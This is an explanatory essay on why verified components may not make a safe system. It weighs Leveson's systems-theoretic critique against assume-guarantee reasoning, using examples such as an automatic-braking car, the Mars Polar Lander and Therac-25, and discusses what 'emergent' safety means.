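# Why verified components do not establish a safe system: the systems-theoretic critique and the reply from assume-guarantee reasoning

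## Components, hazards and proofs: the background

System safety is the branch of engineering that aims to prevent machines, and the organisations that run them, from killing people or destroying things of value. Formal verification is a branch of computer science that proves mathematical statements about how programs and machines behave. Nobody can design or examine an airliner, a chemical plant or a modern car all at once, so engineers divide it into parts, hand the parts to separate teams or suppliers, and check each part against a written description of what it must do. Both fields are concerned with what those checks establish about the assembled system.

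Safety engineers who follow Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology think verifying components is worth less than it seems, because accidents often result from how sound parts interact. Researchers in formal verification reply that proofs about the parts can be combined into a proof about the whole, provided the description of each part also states what that part needs from its surroundings. Both groups give narrow technical senses to everyday words such as "safe", "correct" and "hazard", and much of the argument depends on those senses.

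### A car that brakes by itself

An imaginary car with automatic emergency braking illustrates the terms. A camera module (a camera and a trained neural network that processes its images) detects a stationary obstacle in the lane, a planner decides to brake, and actuators, which turn electronic commands into physical force, apply the brakes. A human driver supervises and can intervene.

| Part or condition | What holds |
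|---|---|
| Camera module | detects a stationary obstacle at 60 m or more |
| Planner and actuators | bring full braking within 0.7 s of detection |
| Brakes | slow the car by at least 6 m/s² at full braking |
| Speed of the car | at most 22 m/s (about 79 km/h) |
| Driver | supervises |

Verification researchers like the example of a braking car because it is small but still combines software with heavy machinery. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) models the car as a safety supervisor, a vehicle that responds to commands and a module that predicts the distance to an obstacle. It derives what these parts and their surroundings must provide for the car to stay clear of the obstacle at every time step. *ScenicProver* (2025) divides its braking car into perception, control and actuator components.

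A component is a part of a system with its own specification, which is a written statement of what the component must do. The camera module, the planner and the brakes are components. So is the driver, because the design gives the driver a job, although nobody can specify a person as tightly as a brake. The speed limit of 22 m/s is a condition on how people use the car, not a component, and nothing in the table enforces it.

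An interface is the list of signals and quantities through which designers intend a component and its surroundings to affect each other. The camera module's interface, for example, consists of light as input and an obstacle's position as output. A component's environment is everything it interacts with, whether or not anyone listed it. The planner's environment consists of the camera module, the actuators, the road and the driver. The planner is also part of the environment of each of these, so an assumption about a component's environment is often an assumption about how other components behave.

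Verification means showing that a component, or a mathematical model of it, meets its specification. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) distinguishes it from testing, where engineers feed chosen inputs to the component and compare the results with the specification. A proof covers every case in the model, not only the inputs someone chose. Neither method can reveal that the specification itself requires the wrong thing, which is the job of validation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) repeats the profession's usual distinction: verification is about whether engineers built the system right, and validation is about whether they built the right system.

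The terms "loss" and "hazard" come from safety engineering. In their handbook on hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as any outcome that the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, a wrecked vehicle, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive data. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment. For the braking car, the obvious hazard is that it does not keep a safe distance from an obstacle ahead.

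Under that definition, a hazard belongs to the system as a whole, so "brake failure" does not qualify; Leveson and Thomas list it among the possible causes of a hazard. An analyst who starts from brake failure will not look at the ways a car can get too close to an obstacle with its brakes in perfect order. The clause about worst-case surroundings also separates what designers can influence from what they cannot. A nuclear plant that releases radioactive material may harm nobody if the wind blows the right way, but its designers can influence only the release, not the wind. Likewise, a car about to hit a parked van is in a hazardous state even if the van pulls away a moment before the collision.

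### Correct, reliable and safe

A component is correct if its behaviour agrees with its specification. Its reliability is the probability that it will meet that specification over a given time under given conditions. A brake can have a correct design and still be unreliable, because pads wear down and seals perish. Software does not wear out in this way. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), observes that software typically leads to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a system where that behaviour is unsafe.

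*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss. This definition does not mention a specification, which is why safety need not coincide with correctness or reliability.

Leveson considers a chemical plant reliable but unsafe if it turns out its product day after day while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. If the plant's specification also forbade toxic releases, the leaking plant would no longer meet it, and a formal proof could use that extra line. But somebody has to think of the danger before anyone can write the line. Leveson handles the case by separating requirements, which come from the plant's purpose, from constraints, which limit the acceptable ways of pursuing that purpose.

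In the opposite case, a plant operator ignores the prescribed procedure because following it that day would cause an accident. The operator is unreliable by the standard of the procedure, but makes the plant safer. Leveson adds that operators contributed to the serious 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, by following the instructions from their training.

Reliability and safety sometimes conflict within one piece of hardware. A stronger pressure tank is more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, it does so at a higher pressure and may cause more damage.

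Leveson also gives an example close to that of the braking car. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody would conclude that the brakes had failed. They worked as designed, but stopping in time would have required more than they were designed to do. Failure is defined relative to a specification and a set of assumed conditions, and a collision can happen with every component inside its limits.

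### Where the two positions come from

The safety side of the dispute draws heavily on the sociologist Charles Perrow. After Three Mile Island, he developed the idea that accidents are "normal" in some technologies, which he published in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe the theory's two ingredients. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions between parts that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others. Perrow held that when both are present, some accidents are impossible to foresee or prevent, and that people should not build the system if their consequences would be extreme.

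Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's diagnosis but not his fatalism. They read him as considering only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means adding spare parts and extra protective devices and does make a system more complex. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one or loosen the links between parts, and such changes often make a system simpler. Dulac and colleagues add that Perrow concentrated on accidents that begin with failures, although parts that work as intended can also combine to cause an accident. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident.

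Leveson recalls coming to the subject in the first week of a new job in a computer science department, when a safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft called about a torpedo project and a new problem called "software safety". Leveson's textbook *Safeware* followed in 1995. By about 2000 Leveson had grown discouraged because engineers were diligently performing safety analyses that did not seem to have much effect on accidents. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) proposed a replacement for the theory behind those analyses, and *Engineering a Safer World* (copyright 2011, often cited as 2012) gave the full account.

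The replacement is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than as chains of failures. Leveson, Thomas and others built a hazard analysis method on it called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), in which analysts search a diagram of the system's controllers for commands that could lead to a hazard. According to Leveson, STPA is now widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, and less so in process industries such as chemicals.

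The formal side is older. In 1949 Alan Turing wrote three pages on how to check that a program is right. He suggested that the programmer write down definite assertions, which a checker could confirm one at a time and from which the correctness of the whole program would follow. The hope of proving the whole sound by checking its parts was there from the start. Some twenty years later Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare turned the idea into a logic for programs that run alone.

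Programs that run in parallel are harder to verify, because one can change a value that another has stored and will use again. In 1981 Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published one of the earliest proof rules for parallel programs that communicate by sending messages. Two years later Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, dealt with programs that share storage. Jones added two statements to each program's specification. The rely-condition records what interference the developer may assume from other programs, and the guarantee-condition limits the interference the program may cause. The developer then has to show that each program's guarantee-condition satisfies the rely-conditions of the others.

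Jones had a practical reason for this. Under earlier methods, developers finished the programs, proved each one correct in isolation and only then checked that the proofs did not interfere with one another. A mistaken assumption could therefore come to light at the end, after people had built a great deal on it. With the assumptions written into the specification, each team could go on to its next step using the specification alone. Jones was right to call the work "tentative" in the title, because the method covered a narrow class of problems and did not yet handle deadlock, in which programs wait for each other forever.

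Such a pair of statements is now called a contract. It states what a component assumes about its environment and what it guarantees when that assumption holds. In the braking car, the planner and actuators might assume that the camera module reports an obstacle at 60 m or more, and guarantee full braking within 0.7 s of the report. Assume-guarantee reasoning means proving a property of the system from the contracts of its components. Incer Romeo compares contracts to the legal agreements in a supply chain, which a manufacturer gives to suppliers knowing in advance that the assembled system will meet its specification.

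As evidence that putting systems together is hard, the same thesis quotes Leveson's 2004 paper on accidents that arise in interactions between components. So the two traditions agree about the problem more than their quarrel suggests. They differ over the remedy, and also over the goal, since a system that meets its specification is safe only if the specification excludes every hazard.

### Why learned components sharpen the dispute

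A learned component, such as the camera module, takes its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. No engineer can specify in pixels what an obstacle looks like, so developers commonly judge such a module by its score on a collection of test images. The "AUC" in the title of Kroll and colleagues' paper is one such score (the area under a curve that records how well a classifier separates two classes). They regard benchmark results, robustness to disturbed inputs and measures of "alignment" as properties of a component that are necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety. In their view, treating a large model as a single component does not help, because it only groups together a vast number of parts, inputs and human decisions.

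Their evidence is mostly past disasters in spaceflight, medicine, aviation and finance, so it does not show how often AI systems go wrong in this way. The logical point holds regardless, and a case from health care illustrates it. Developers built a model to pick out high-risk patients for extra care and used the cost of each patient's past treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. In the United States, Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, and the model systematically underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

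Both traditions are now adapting their tools to parts like these. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) apply STPA to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The earlier paper analyses the system in which a company deploys a model, and leaves the processes inside the model to a separate field of research. *RL-STPA* (2026) finds that the steps of STPA map clearly onto conventionally engineered parts, but that analysts have to reinterpret them for controllers that learn by trial and reward.

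In formal verification, contracts for learned components tend to be probabilistic. *ScenicProver* gives even the actuator, a conventional component, a contract of this kind, which states with 99.9% confidence that a maximal braking command slows the car by a given amount with a probability of at least 99%. The contract is justified on the basis that outside testing could establish these figures. The reliability of any proof about the whole car that uses this contract is therefore limited by the quality of those tests and by how closely the test track resembles the road.

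## The argument that correct components can make an unsafe system

Leveson's case against relying on verified components has five premises:

1. A hazard is a state of the whole system.
2. A component is correct only relative to its requirements, which somebody else usually wrote.
3. Accidents happen in which no component failed.
4. Nobody can judge what a component contributes to a hazard without looking at the rest of the system.
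5. Formal verification shows only that two formal models agree, and no complete model of a complex physical system exists.

These premises could support a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak conclusion is that proofs about components do not establish safety without a further argument about the whole system. The strong conclusion is that no collection of facts about components could ever establish it, so reasoning from the parts to the whole cannot work. If only the weak conclusion holds, engineers can supply the missing argument.

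### What the definitions settle

The first two premises are mostly definitions. Software illustrates the point about hazards because a program cannot burn or explode. Leveson notes that it causes harm only when its output controls something physical. The inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that launcher, but its reuse in the Ariane 5 led to an explosion. Components do have hazards of their own. A valve with sharp edges can cut the person who handles it, but the edges don't affect whether the valve lets a chemical plant release toxic gas.

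Leveson points out that a component without any requirements cannot fail, whatever it does. Writing the safety of the system into each component's requirements may not be enough, because safety requirements can conflict. The doors of an automated train must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, but they must also open anywhere in an emergency. Nobody can verify a door controller against both requirements until someone considers the train as a whole and decides which takes precedence and how the controller will detect an emergency.

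Definitions alone cannot show that anything goes wrong in practice. For that, the argument needs accidents.

### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's main example of a component interaction accident is the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft that reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. In her account, the landing legs and the software both met their requirements. The legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded, which was expected, but the software engineers had been told to treat such signals as a landing, so the software shut down the engines during the descent.

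The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, investigated the loss and gave a more complicated account. Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the foot touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and counted two consecutive positive readings from one leg as a landing. It could act on that result only in the last 40 m of the descent.

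The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 m, while the lander still hung from its parachute. In tests, the jolt typically set off a leg's sensor for between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A pulse of 20 milliseconds or more always covered two readings, which was enough for the software to record a landing for that leg. The software never cleared that record. About a minute later, when the radar detected a height of 40 m, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck on. None was, because the jolt had long since ended. With the check passed, the software could now act on the recorded landing, and it cut the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 m/s.

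This account is a reconstruction, because the spacecraft sent no data during its descent. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) could not rule out other causes but expresses little doubt about this one. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander in a chamber that simulated Martian conditions. Both times, at least one leg produced a pulse long enough to stop the engines.

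JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* traces the error to a missing sentence. The system requirements prohibited any use of the touchdown data until the lander was 12 m above the surface, a figure that engineers later raised to 40 m. Engineers left that sentence out when they turned the system requirements into a software specification. They kept the requirement that the software start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, which was there because sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on earlier missions. The programmers were therefore never instructed to ignore the early readings.

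Whether a component failed depends on which requirements it is judged against. The code met the software specification but violated the system requirements, because it acted on data from 1,500 m up. Leveson's description of the accident is therefore true only by the software specification.

A proof that the code met its own specification would have succeeded, and the lander would still have crashed. This one counterexample is enough to establish the weak conclusion, that correct components do not always make a safe system. But the accident does not support the strong conclusion, because anyone who had combined the length of the pulses, the rate of the readings and the uncleared record could have predicted the crash.

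The project already had most of these facts. JPL found that a leg test on 16 June 1997 had revealed the pulses. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 they unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were miswired. They corrected the wiring and did not repeat the test. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of loss, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them. An engineer testing the next lander discovered the flaw after mistakenly pressing the touchdown button too early and letting go, because the engines shut down anyway. The fix was one line of code that resets the record.

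### From each component to all of them

The braking car illustrates Leveson's fourth premise. Suppose the driver travels at 30 m/s instead of 22 m/s. The car covers 21 m in the 0.7 s before full braking and another 75 m while it slows at 6 m/s². It therefore needs 96 m to stop, but the camera module's specification guarantees detection only at 60 m. Every component still meets its specification. Whether 60 m is a safe detection range depends on the car's speed, braking delay and deceleration as well as on the camera.

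This is the only premise that seems to support the strong conclusion, and it does so less than it appears to. It shows that facts about any one component do not determine whether the car is safe. It does not follow that facts about all the components together fail to determine this, which is what the strong conclusion requires. No single number in a sum determines the total, but all the numbers together do. The calculation above used only the components' figures, the speed of the car and the laws of motion.

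A defender of the strong conclusion could reply that the car's speed and the way its parts connect are not facts about components. This is true, but it makes the strong conclusion nearly trivial, because engineers can add those facts to the list. A more interesting version would have to claim that some behaviour of the whole cannot be derived even from the longer list. None of the five premises includes that claim, so Leveson's appeal to emergence would have to be its only support.

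An engineer also does not always have to consider all the other components. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, explains how designers can limit what they need to examine. Two components are decoupled if the behaviour of one does not affect the other. If the designers of an online shop strictly separate billing from product search, nobody has to study the search code to show that the shop never bills the wrong amount. Design therefore partly determines how far a component's contribution depends on the rest, although someone still has to show that the separation is real.

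### What a proof is about

The premise about formal verification is logically correct. A proof relates a mathematical description of the program to a mathematical description of what the program should do, and neither is the physical machine. It is also true that nobody has a complete mathematical model of a complex physical process, but a proof about the braking car does not need a complete theory of tyres. It needs the assumption that the brakes decelerate the car at 6 m/s² or more, and its result applies wherever that assumption is true. On ice the assumption is false, so the result does not apply.

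Engineers have reason to be wary of proofs because a model can differ from the world it describes. This is not an objection to verifying components in particular, since the same problem would affect a proof about a model of the entire system, with every interaction included, or a hazard analysis based on a diagram.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives some evidence of where such gaps appear in practice. The researchers looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system is a group of computers that cooperate over a network, in this case to keep consistent copies of the same data. The researchers read the code and documentation, deliberately disturbed the network and the file system, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred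 in the others.

The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven concerned the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols, the complex rules by which the computers coordinate, although they worked for more than eight months and searched specifically for protocol bugs.

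Many of the bugs came from false assumptions about something outside the proof. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its shim layer sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so users could see the effect of an update without the update itself. In IronFleet, if the underlying prover crashed, a supporting tool could report that any program had passed verification, even one that asserted a falsehood. The researchers also changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable its protection against carrying out the same request twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require that protection. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, since they understood the required property differently.

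Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, and 12 of them concerned protocols. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the verified systems were research prototypes, far smaller and with many fewer features. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems after such a long search is good evidence that verification worked where the developers applied it. The bugs they did find were in the parts that the proofs relied on but did not cover, as one would expect from Leveson's argument. Those parts could still be tested, and a toolkit that the researchers aimed at them detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

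### Are the requirements always to blame?

Leveson also makes a much bolder, empirical claim. She says that in 40 years she has seen hundreds of software-related accidents, and none came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. In her judgement, formal verification would not have prevented any of them.

Jackson reports that Donald MacKenzie studied fatal accidents attributed to software problems and found coding errors cited as the cause in only 3% of cases. Problems with requirements and usability were far more common.

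Both findings, however, come from accidents, which are a filtered sample. Companies check critical code heavily before release, so they remove many of the coding errors that might have killed someone. A low number of accidents from coding errors therefore does not show that checking code is useless. Jackson acknowledges that the number may reflect success in improving code. He also describes the records as very poor. In 2009 no American agency was responsible for investigating software failures, and the authorities learned of perhaps one in 40 medical device failures. Coding flaws cause a much larger share of the problems in security, where attackers look for them.

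The accident record cannot show how often verified components produce a safe system, because nobody counts the accidents that verification prevented. Even so, one genuine case is enough to show that correct components can make an unsafe system, though the claim that verification would have prevented none of the accidents is harder to defend.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, is a particularly awkward case for that claim. It gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and Leveson and Clark Turner published the best-known investigation in 1993. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, one part of the program could register the correction while another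 did not. The strong beam could then reach the patient without first hitting the target. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the relative timing of activities that run at the same time. It looks like an ordinary coding error of a kind that formal tools are good at finding.

Leveson's claim can be defended because the manufacturer had written very little software specification, so the programmers had no complete requirements to implement wrongly. It had also left out the independent hardware interlocks that protected patients from the same software error in an earlier model, the Therac-20. Kroll and colleagues add that overconfidence in the design and poor risk assessment contributed, because they led people to ignore or discount the incidents.

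But this defence makes the claim impossible to refute, because it counts any coding error as a flaw in the requirements if a fuller requirement would have ruled it out. And an attempt to prove that the strong beam never fires without the target in place would very likely have exposed the race condition. Such a proof would concern a hazard of the whole machine, so the case does not justify verifying components one at a time. It does suggest that formal verification can prevent accidents when engineers verify the right property. The Mars Polar Lander case suggests the same, because comparing the software specification with the system requirements would have revealed the missing sentence.

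### Arguing from the code to the world

Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, agrees that the code is rarely the weakest point. To supply the missing argument, he proposes that developers state the critical property in terms of the physical world and then argue that it holds, accounting for every link between the code and the world, including the people who operate the system.

Jackson illustrates the need for this with an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. The software blocked reverse thrust, which helps an aircraft slow down, unless the wheels were turning, because turning wheels were taken to mean that the aircraft was on the ground. The runway was wet and the aircraft skimmed over the water, so its wheels did not turn, the software kept reverse thrust off, and the aircraft overran the runway. The software met its requirement. Jackson suggests that if engineers had written the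 requirement in terms of being on the ground, someone might have examined the assumption that an aircraft is on the ground exactly when its wheels are turning. He acknowledges that his account is simplified.

He calls the argument a dependability case. It should be checkable by an outsider, free of gaps, and explicit about who is responsible for each assumption that the developers cannot justify themselves. In radiotherapy the critical property is that the patient does not receive an excessive dose, and calculating the beam settings correctly is only one step towards it. For the braking car, the property would be keeping a safe distance from obstacles, and the case would have to cover the camera, the planner, the actuators, the brakes, the road and the driver.

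A formal proof can supply some of these links, though it may rest on unstated assumptions. For a generation, programmers relied on a version of binary search, a method of finding an item in a sorted list, that computer scientists had proved correct. Joshua Bloch found that it failed on very long lists, because the sum of two positions could exceed the largest whole number the program could represent. The proof rested on the assumption that this would not happen, which was reasonable when computer memories were too small to hold such lists.

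Jackson in effect accepts the weak conclusion and rejects the strong one, since a dependability case consists largely of facts about components and their connections. He admits that such a case may be expensive to construct. It also depends on someone choosing the right property, and Leveson would concentrate the effort on that choice.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Perrow was more pessimistic. If nobody can foresee or prevent some accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems, no argument can establish that such a system is safe. Dulac and colleagues reply mainly that redundancy is not the only remedy. That reply does not explain how engineers can guard against an accident they have not imagined, but Dulac and colleagues also argue that engineers need not predict every sequence of events. Lifeboats help passengers regardless of why the ship is sinking, and a thorough hazard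 analysis can prevent whole classes of accidents.

They also point to air traffic control, which its designers deliberately decoupled. Controllers work in separate sectors with tightly limited handovers, and aircraft stay far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. Similarly, a car that keeps a longer gap to the vehicle in front has more time to brake, but longer gaps reduce the road's capacity.

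Dulac and colleagues concede that the safety of such loosely coupled systems seems to support Perrow's theory. Their example at the other extreme is the Space Shuttle. At any time, it had more than 3,000 waivers for a little over 4,000 components in the most critical categories. These waivers allowed it to fly with problems that engineers had not fully resolved. Dulac and colleagues believe that simpler and more loosely coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but they give no general way to find such a design. In their view, how much performance to give up for safety is partly a moral and political question. They make a good case that accidents are not inevitable in principle, but this does not show that a particular tightly coupled system is safe.

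### Benchmarks as evidence about components

In machine learning, the evidence about a component is usually a benchmark score rather than a proof. Kroll and colleagues complain that AI developers routinely treat such scores as if they described the system in use. They use "AI system" to mean the model together with the data pipelines, the user interface, the review procedures and the incentives of the people involved.

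One of their cases shows the danger of using evidence about a component in one system to justify its use in another. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence for its use in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft in important ways that pilots did not know about. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

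A benchmark score is in some ways weaker evidence than a proof, because it measures performance only on the examples in the benchmark. The camera module could score extremely well and still miss almost every obstacle of one rare type, so the score does not establish that the module meets its specification. Even if it did, the questions about the car's speed, brakes and driver would remain.

Kroll and colleagues overreach when they discuss remedies. They list filters, guardrails and monitoring after deployment alongside alignment training, and object that many of these approaches confuse safety with better functionality. But a filter that blocks dangerous outputs is a safeguard outside the model, much like a hardware interlock on a radiotherapy machine. A systems theorist would recommend adding such safeguards, provided that someone also examines how they interact with everything else. Kroll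 and colleagues also insist that people can improve safety but never "solve" it, which sounds close to the strong conclusion, though the disasters they describe support only the weak one.

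## What it means for safety to be an emergent property

Leveson told the trade magazine Control that safety is an emergent property, one that arises when components interact within a larger context. The strong conclusion has no other support left, so it depends largely on what "emergent" means. Authors use the word in several senses, which differ on the disputed question of whether someone who knew enough about the parts could work out the hazards of the whole.

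Safety is an emergent property in the weakest sense of the term, because it is a property of the whole that does not follow from the stated properties of the parts taken separately. *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*, from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, starts from the observation that components do not possess "safety". It concludes that nobody can determine safety by investigating components outside the system. The observation is right, since a camera on a workbench cannot keep a safe distance from anything. How much follows from that observation depends on what else the analyst is allowed to know.

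### Properties that add up and properties that need a formula

*Two limitations of our knowledge of quality* (2016) gives an exact definition. Suppose that systems S1 to Sn combine into a larger system S, and that α is some property, such as mass. The property is compositional if there is a function f for which

α(S) = f(α(S1), …, α(Sn)),

and emergent if there is no such function. For mass, f is simply addition. The important restriction is that f may use only the parts' values of that same property. Take the resonance frequency of an electrical circuit made of a resistor, a coil and a capacitor. A coil alone has no resonance frequency, so f has nothing to work with, and the property is emergent.

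Yet emergence in this sense does not prevent prediction, because a standard formula gives the frequency from other properties of the parts. The frequency is 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the inductance of the coil and C is the capacitance of the capacitor. A coil of 1 millihenry and a capacitor of 1 microfarad give about 5,000 cycles per second.

The braking car's stopping distance is emergent in the same way, because no single component has a stopping distance. At speed v, with a delay t before full braking and a deceleration a, the distance is vt + v²/2a. At 22 m/s this is 15.4 m plus 40.3 m, or 55.7 m, which leaves about 4 m to spare if the camera module detects the obstacle at 60 m.

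The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls a property nominally emergent if a whole can have it and its parts cannot, and resultant if people can predict and explain it from the parts. Being a circle is both, because a single point has no shape, but a figure whose points all lie at the same distance from a centre must be a circle. The car's stopping distance is also both nominally emergent and resultant.

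The analyst also needs to know how the parts are arranged. A camera that meets its specification but faces backward will not help the car avoid a van in front.

### Properties that only a simulation reveals

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, proposed a more demanding sense. A state of the whole is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules governing the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means stepping through every change in turn. Stopping distance is not weakly emergent, because the formula gives it without following the car metre by metre.

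Bedau illustrates the idea with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives if two or three were. One pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, spreads rapidly and scatters debris in all directions. The only known way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it, and it stopped growing after 1,103 steps.

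For Bedau, weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, whether or not people have found them, so even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate the system. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection from some philosophers that a notion based on what cannot be derived can only describe the state of our knowledge. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, takes a similar view in *On Emergent Misbehavior*. He thinks weak emergence reflects the weakness of current theories, and that a quality stops being emergent once somebody explains it. Traffic jams, for example, look emergent until a modeller adds the rule that faster cars cannot overtake in heavy traffic and have to brake. More sophisticated models also predict phantom jams, which have no visible cause.

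Bedau's distinction is sound, since a shortcut that does not exist differs from one that nobody has found. But people can rarely prove that no shortcut exists, so an engineer who calls a hazard weakly emergent is usually guessing.

This matters less for safety than it might seem, because a safety argument needs a bound rather than a forecast. In the Game of Life, a cell responds only to its immediate neighbours, so we can tell without simulation that, for any starting pattern, no living cell will be more than 100 cells outside it after 100 steps. Likewise, engineers only have to show that the car stops within 60 m, without predicting where it will stop on a particular road.

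For some questions about systems, no general method exists. Conway proved that patterns in the Game of Life can carry out every possible computation, so no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will grow forever. *Composition, Cooperation, and Coordination of Computational Systems* (2016) reserves the term "computational emergent" for properties of a whole that no algorithm can compute from the same property of its parts. But an engineer only needs a method that works for one car, and can choose a design that is easy to analyse.

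### Surprise and ignorance

Engineers often use "emergent" to mean unexpected. Bate (2005), in *Dealing with Emergent Properties in Embedded Systems*, applies the term to unanticipated features that appear when developers integrate components. Guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, describes emergent properties as ones that belong to no single element and that the designers may not have expected. These two features often occur separately. For example, a car's stopping distance belongs to no single component, but its designers expect it. Rushby (2013), in *On Emergent Misbehavior And How MILS Could Help*, adds that people can have a good theory of an emergent quality without being able to derive it from the parts, as chemists did before quantum mechanics.

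Whether a behavior is surprising also depends on what the observer knows. The programmers of the Mars Polar Lander did not expect the sensor pulses that probably caused its loss, but the engineers who ran the 1997 leg test had already seen them.

Rushby suspects that emergence is "more glitter than substance" and that emergent misbehaviour is probably just unexpected misbehaviour. Even after engineers have verified a system's components and its design, it can fail in two ways. First, they may have proved properties P, Q and R but overlooked S, which people also cared about. For the braking car, S might be that it never brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag when a lorry is close behind. Trying to prove S would have exposed the problem. Such properties are hard to think of partly because describing them takes words, such as "collision", that appear in no component's specification.

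Engineers may also have overlooked an interaction. Suppose they prove that components A and B together deliver property P, and that A and C together deliver property Q. When all three run together, P may fail even though each component behaves correctly. For example, the car's planner and actuators might deliver full braking within 0.7 s, while the planner and a steering motor keep the car in its lane. If the motor drew enough current to slow the actuators, braking would take longer than 0.7 s even though nothing was broken.

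This example bears on four assumptions that *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of slides on STAMP, attributes to analysis by parts: components operate independently, they act the same alone as in the whole, there are no feedback loops, and analysts can examine interactions in pairs. According to the slides, none of these holds for modern, tightly coupled systems. Rushby's case does show that examining pairs is not enough. Engineers have to check A, B and C together, which they can still do from descriptions of the three.

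Rushby attributes emergent misbehaviour to ignorance of the requirements people will care about, the full behaviour of each component, and the interactions among components. Diligence cannot remove all of this ignorance, because engineers verify simplified models and some systems have no accurate description simpler than themselves. Rushby concludes that widespread emergent misbehaviour seems inevitable. However, he also notes in the 2013 version of the argument that the amount of safety-critical code in aircraft and spacecraft doubles every two years without the accident rate doubling too, which is evidence against that conclusion.

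Stoop, in *Safety*, argues that designers should examine a technology's intrinsic hazards from the start, because properties inherent in a design may show up as "emergent" once the system is operating.

### When analysis by parts works

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) wrote that the whole of a complex system is more than the sum of its parts in a pragmatic sense, not a metaphysical one (quoted in *Complex systems*, 2011). Even if we know the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction, inferring the properties of the whole is not trivial.

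Simon also explained why people can understand complex systems. Many are nearly decomposable, which means that interactions within each part are much denser and faster than interactions between parts (Augier and Simon, quoted in Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems*). Each part behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others only in an aggregate way in the long run.

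Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* recounts Simon's example of heat flowing through an insulated building. Cubicles within one room soon reach the same temperature, while heat crosses the thicker walls between rooms slowly. An engineer can work out how one room warms the next from the average temperature of each room, without considering the individual cubicles.

The braking car also relies on a summary. The neural network in the camera module performs many calculations on every image, but the planner receives only an obstacle's position. The figure of 60 m summarizes everything inside the module, just as an average temperature summarizes the cubicles. On the Mars Polar Lander, the separation between local detail and the rest of the system failed because the software stored a brief sensor pulse that should have remained local.

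Near-decomposability is also only approximate, which is a problem for safety. In *Composing Safe Systems?*, Rushby (2011) observes that reasoning from components generally works for properties that need to hold most of the time, but works less well for those that must hold all the time. When a property that must always hold fails, investigators generally find an interaction that nobody expected. A weak link between two parts may be negligible on nearly every trip and still cause an accident.

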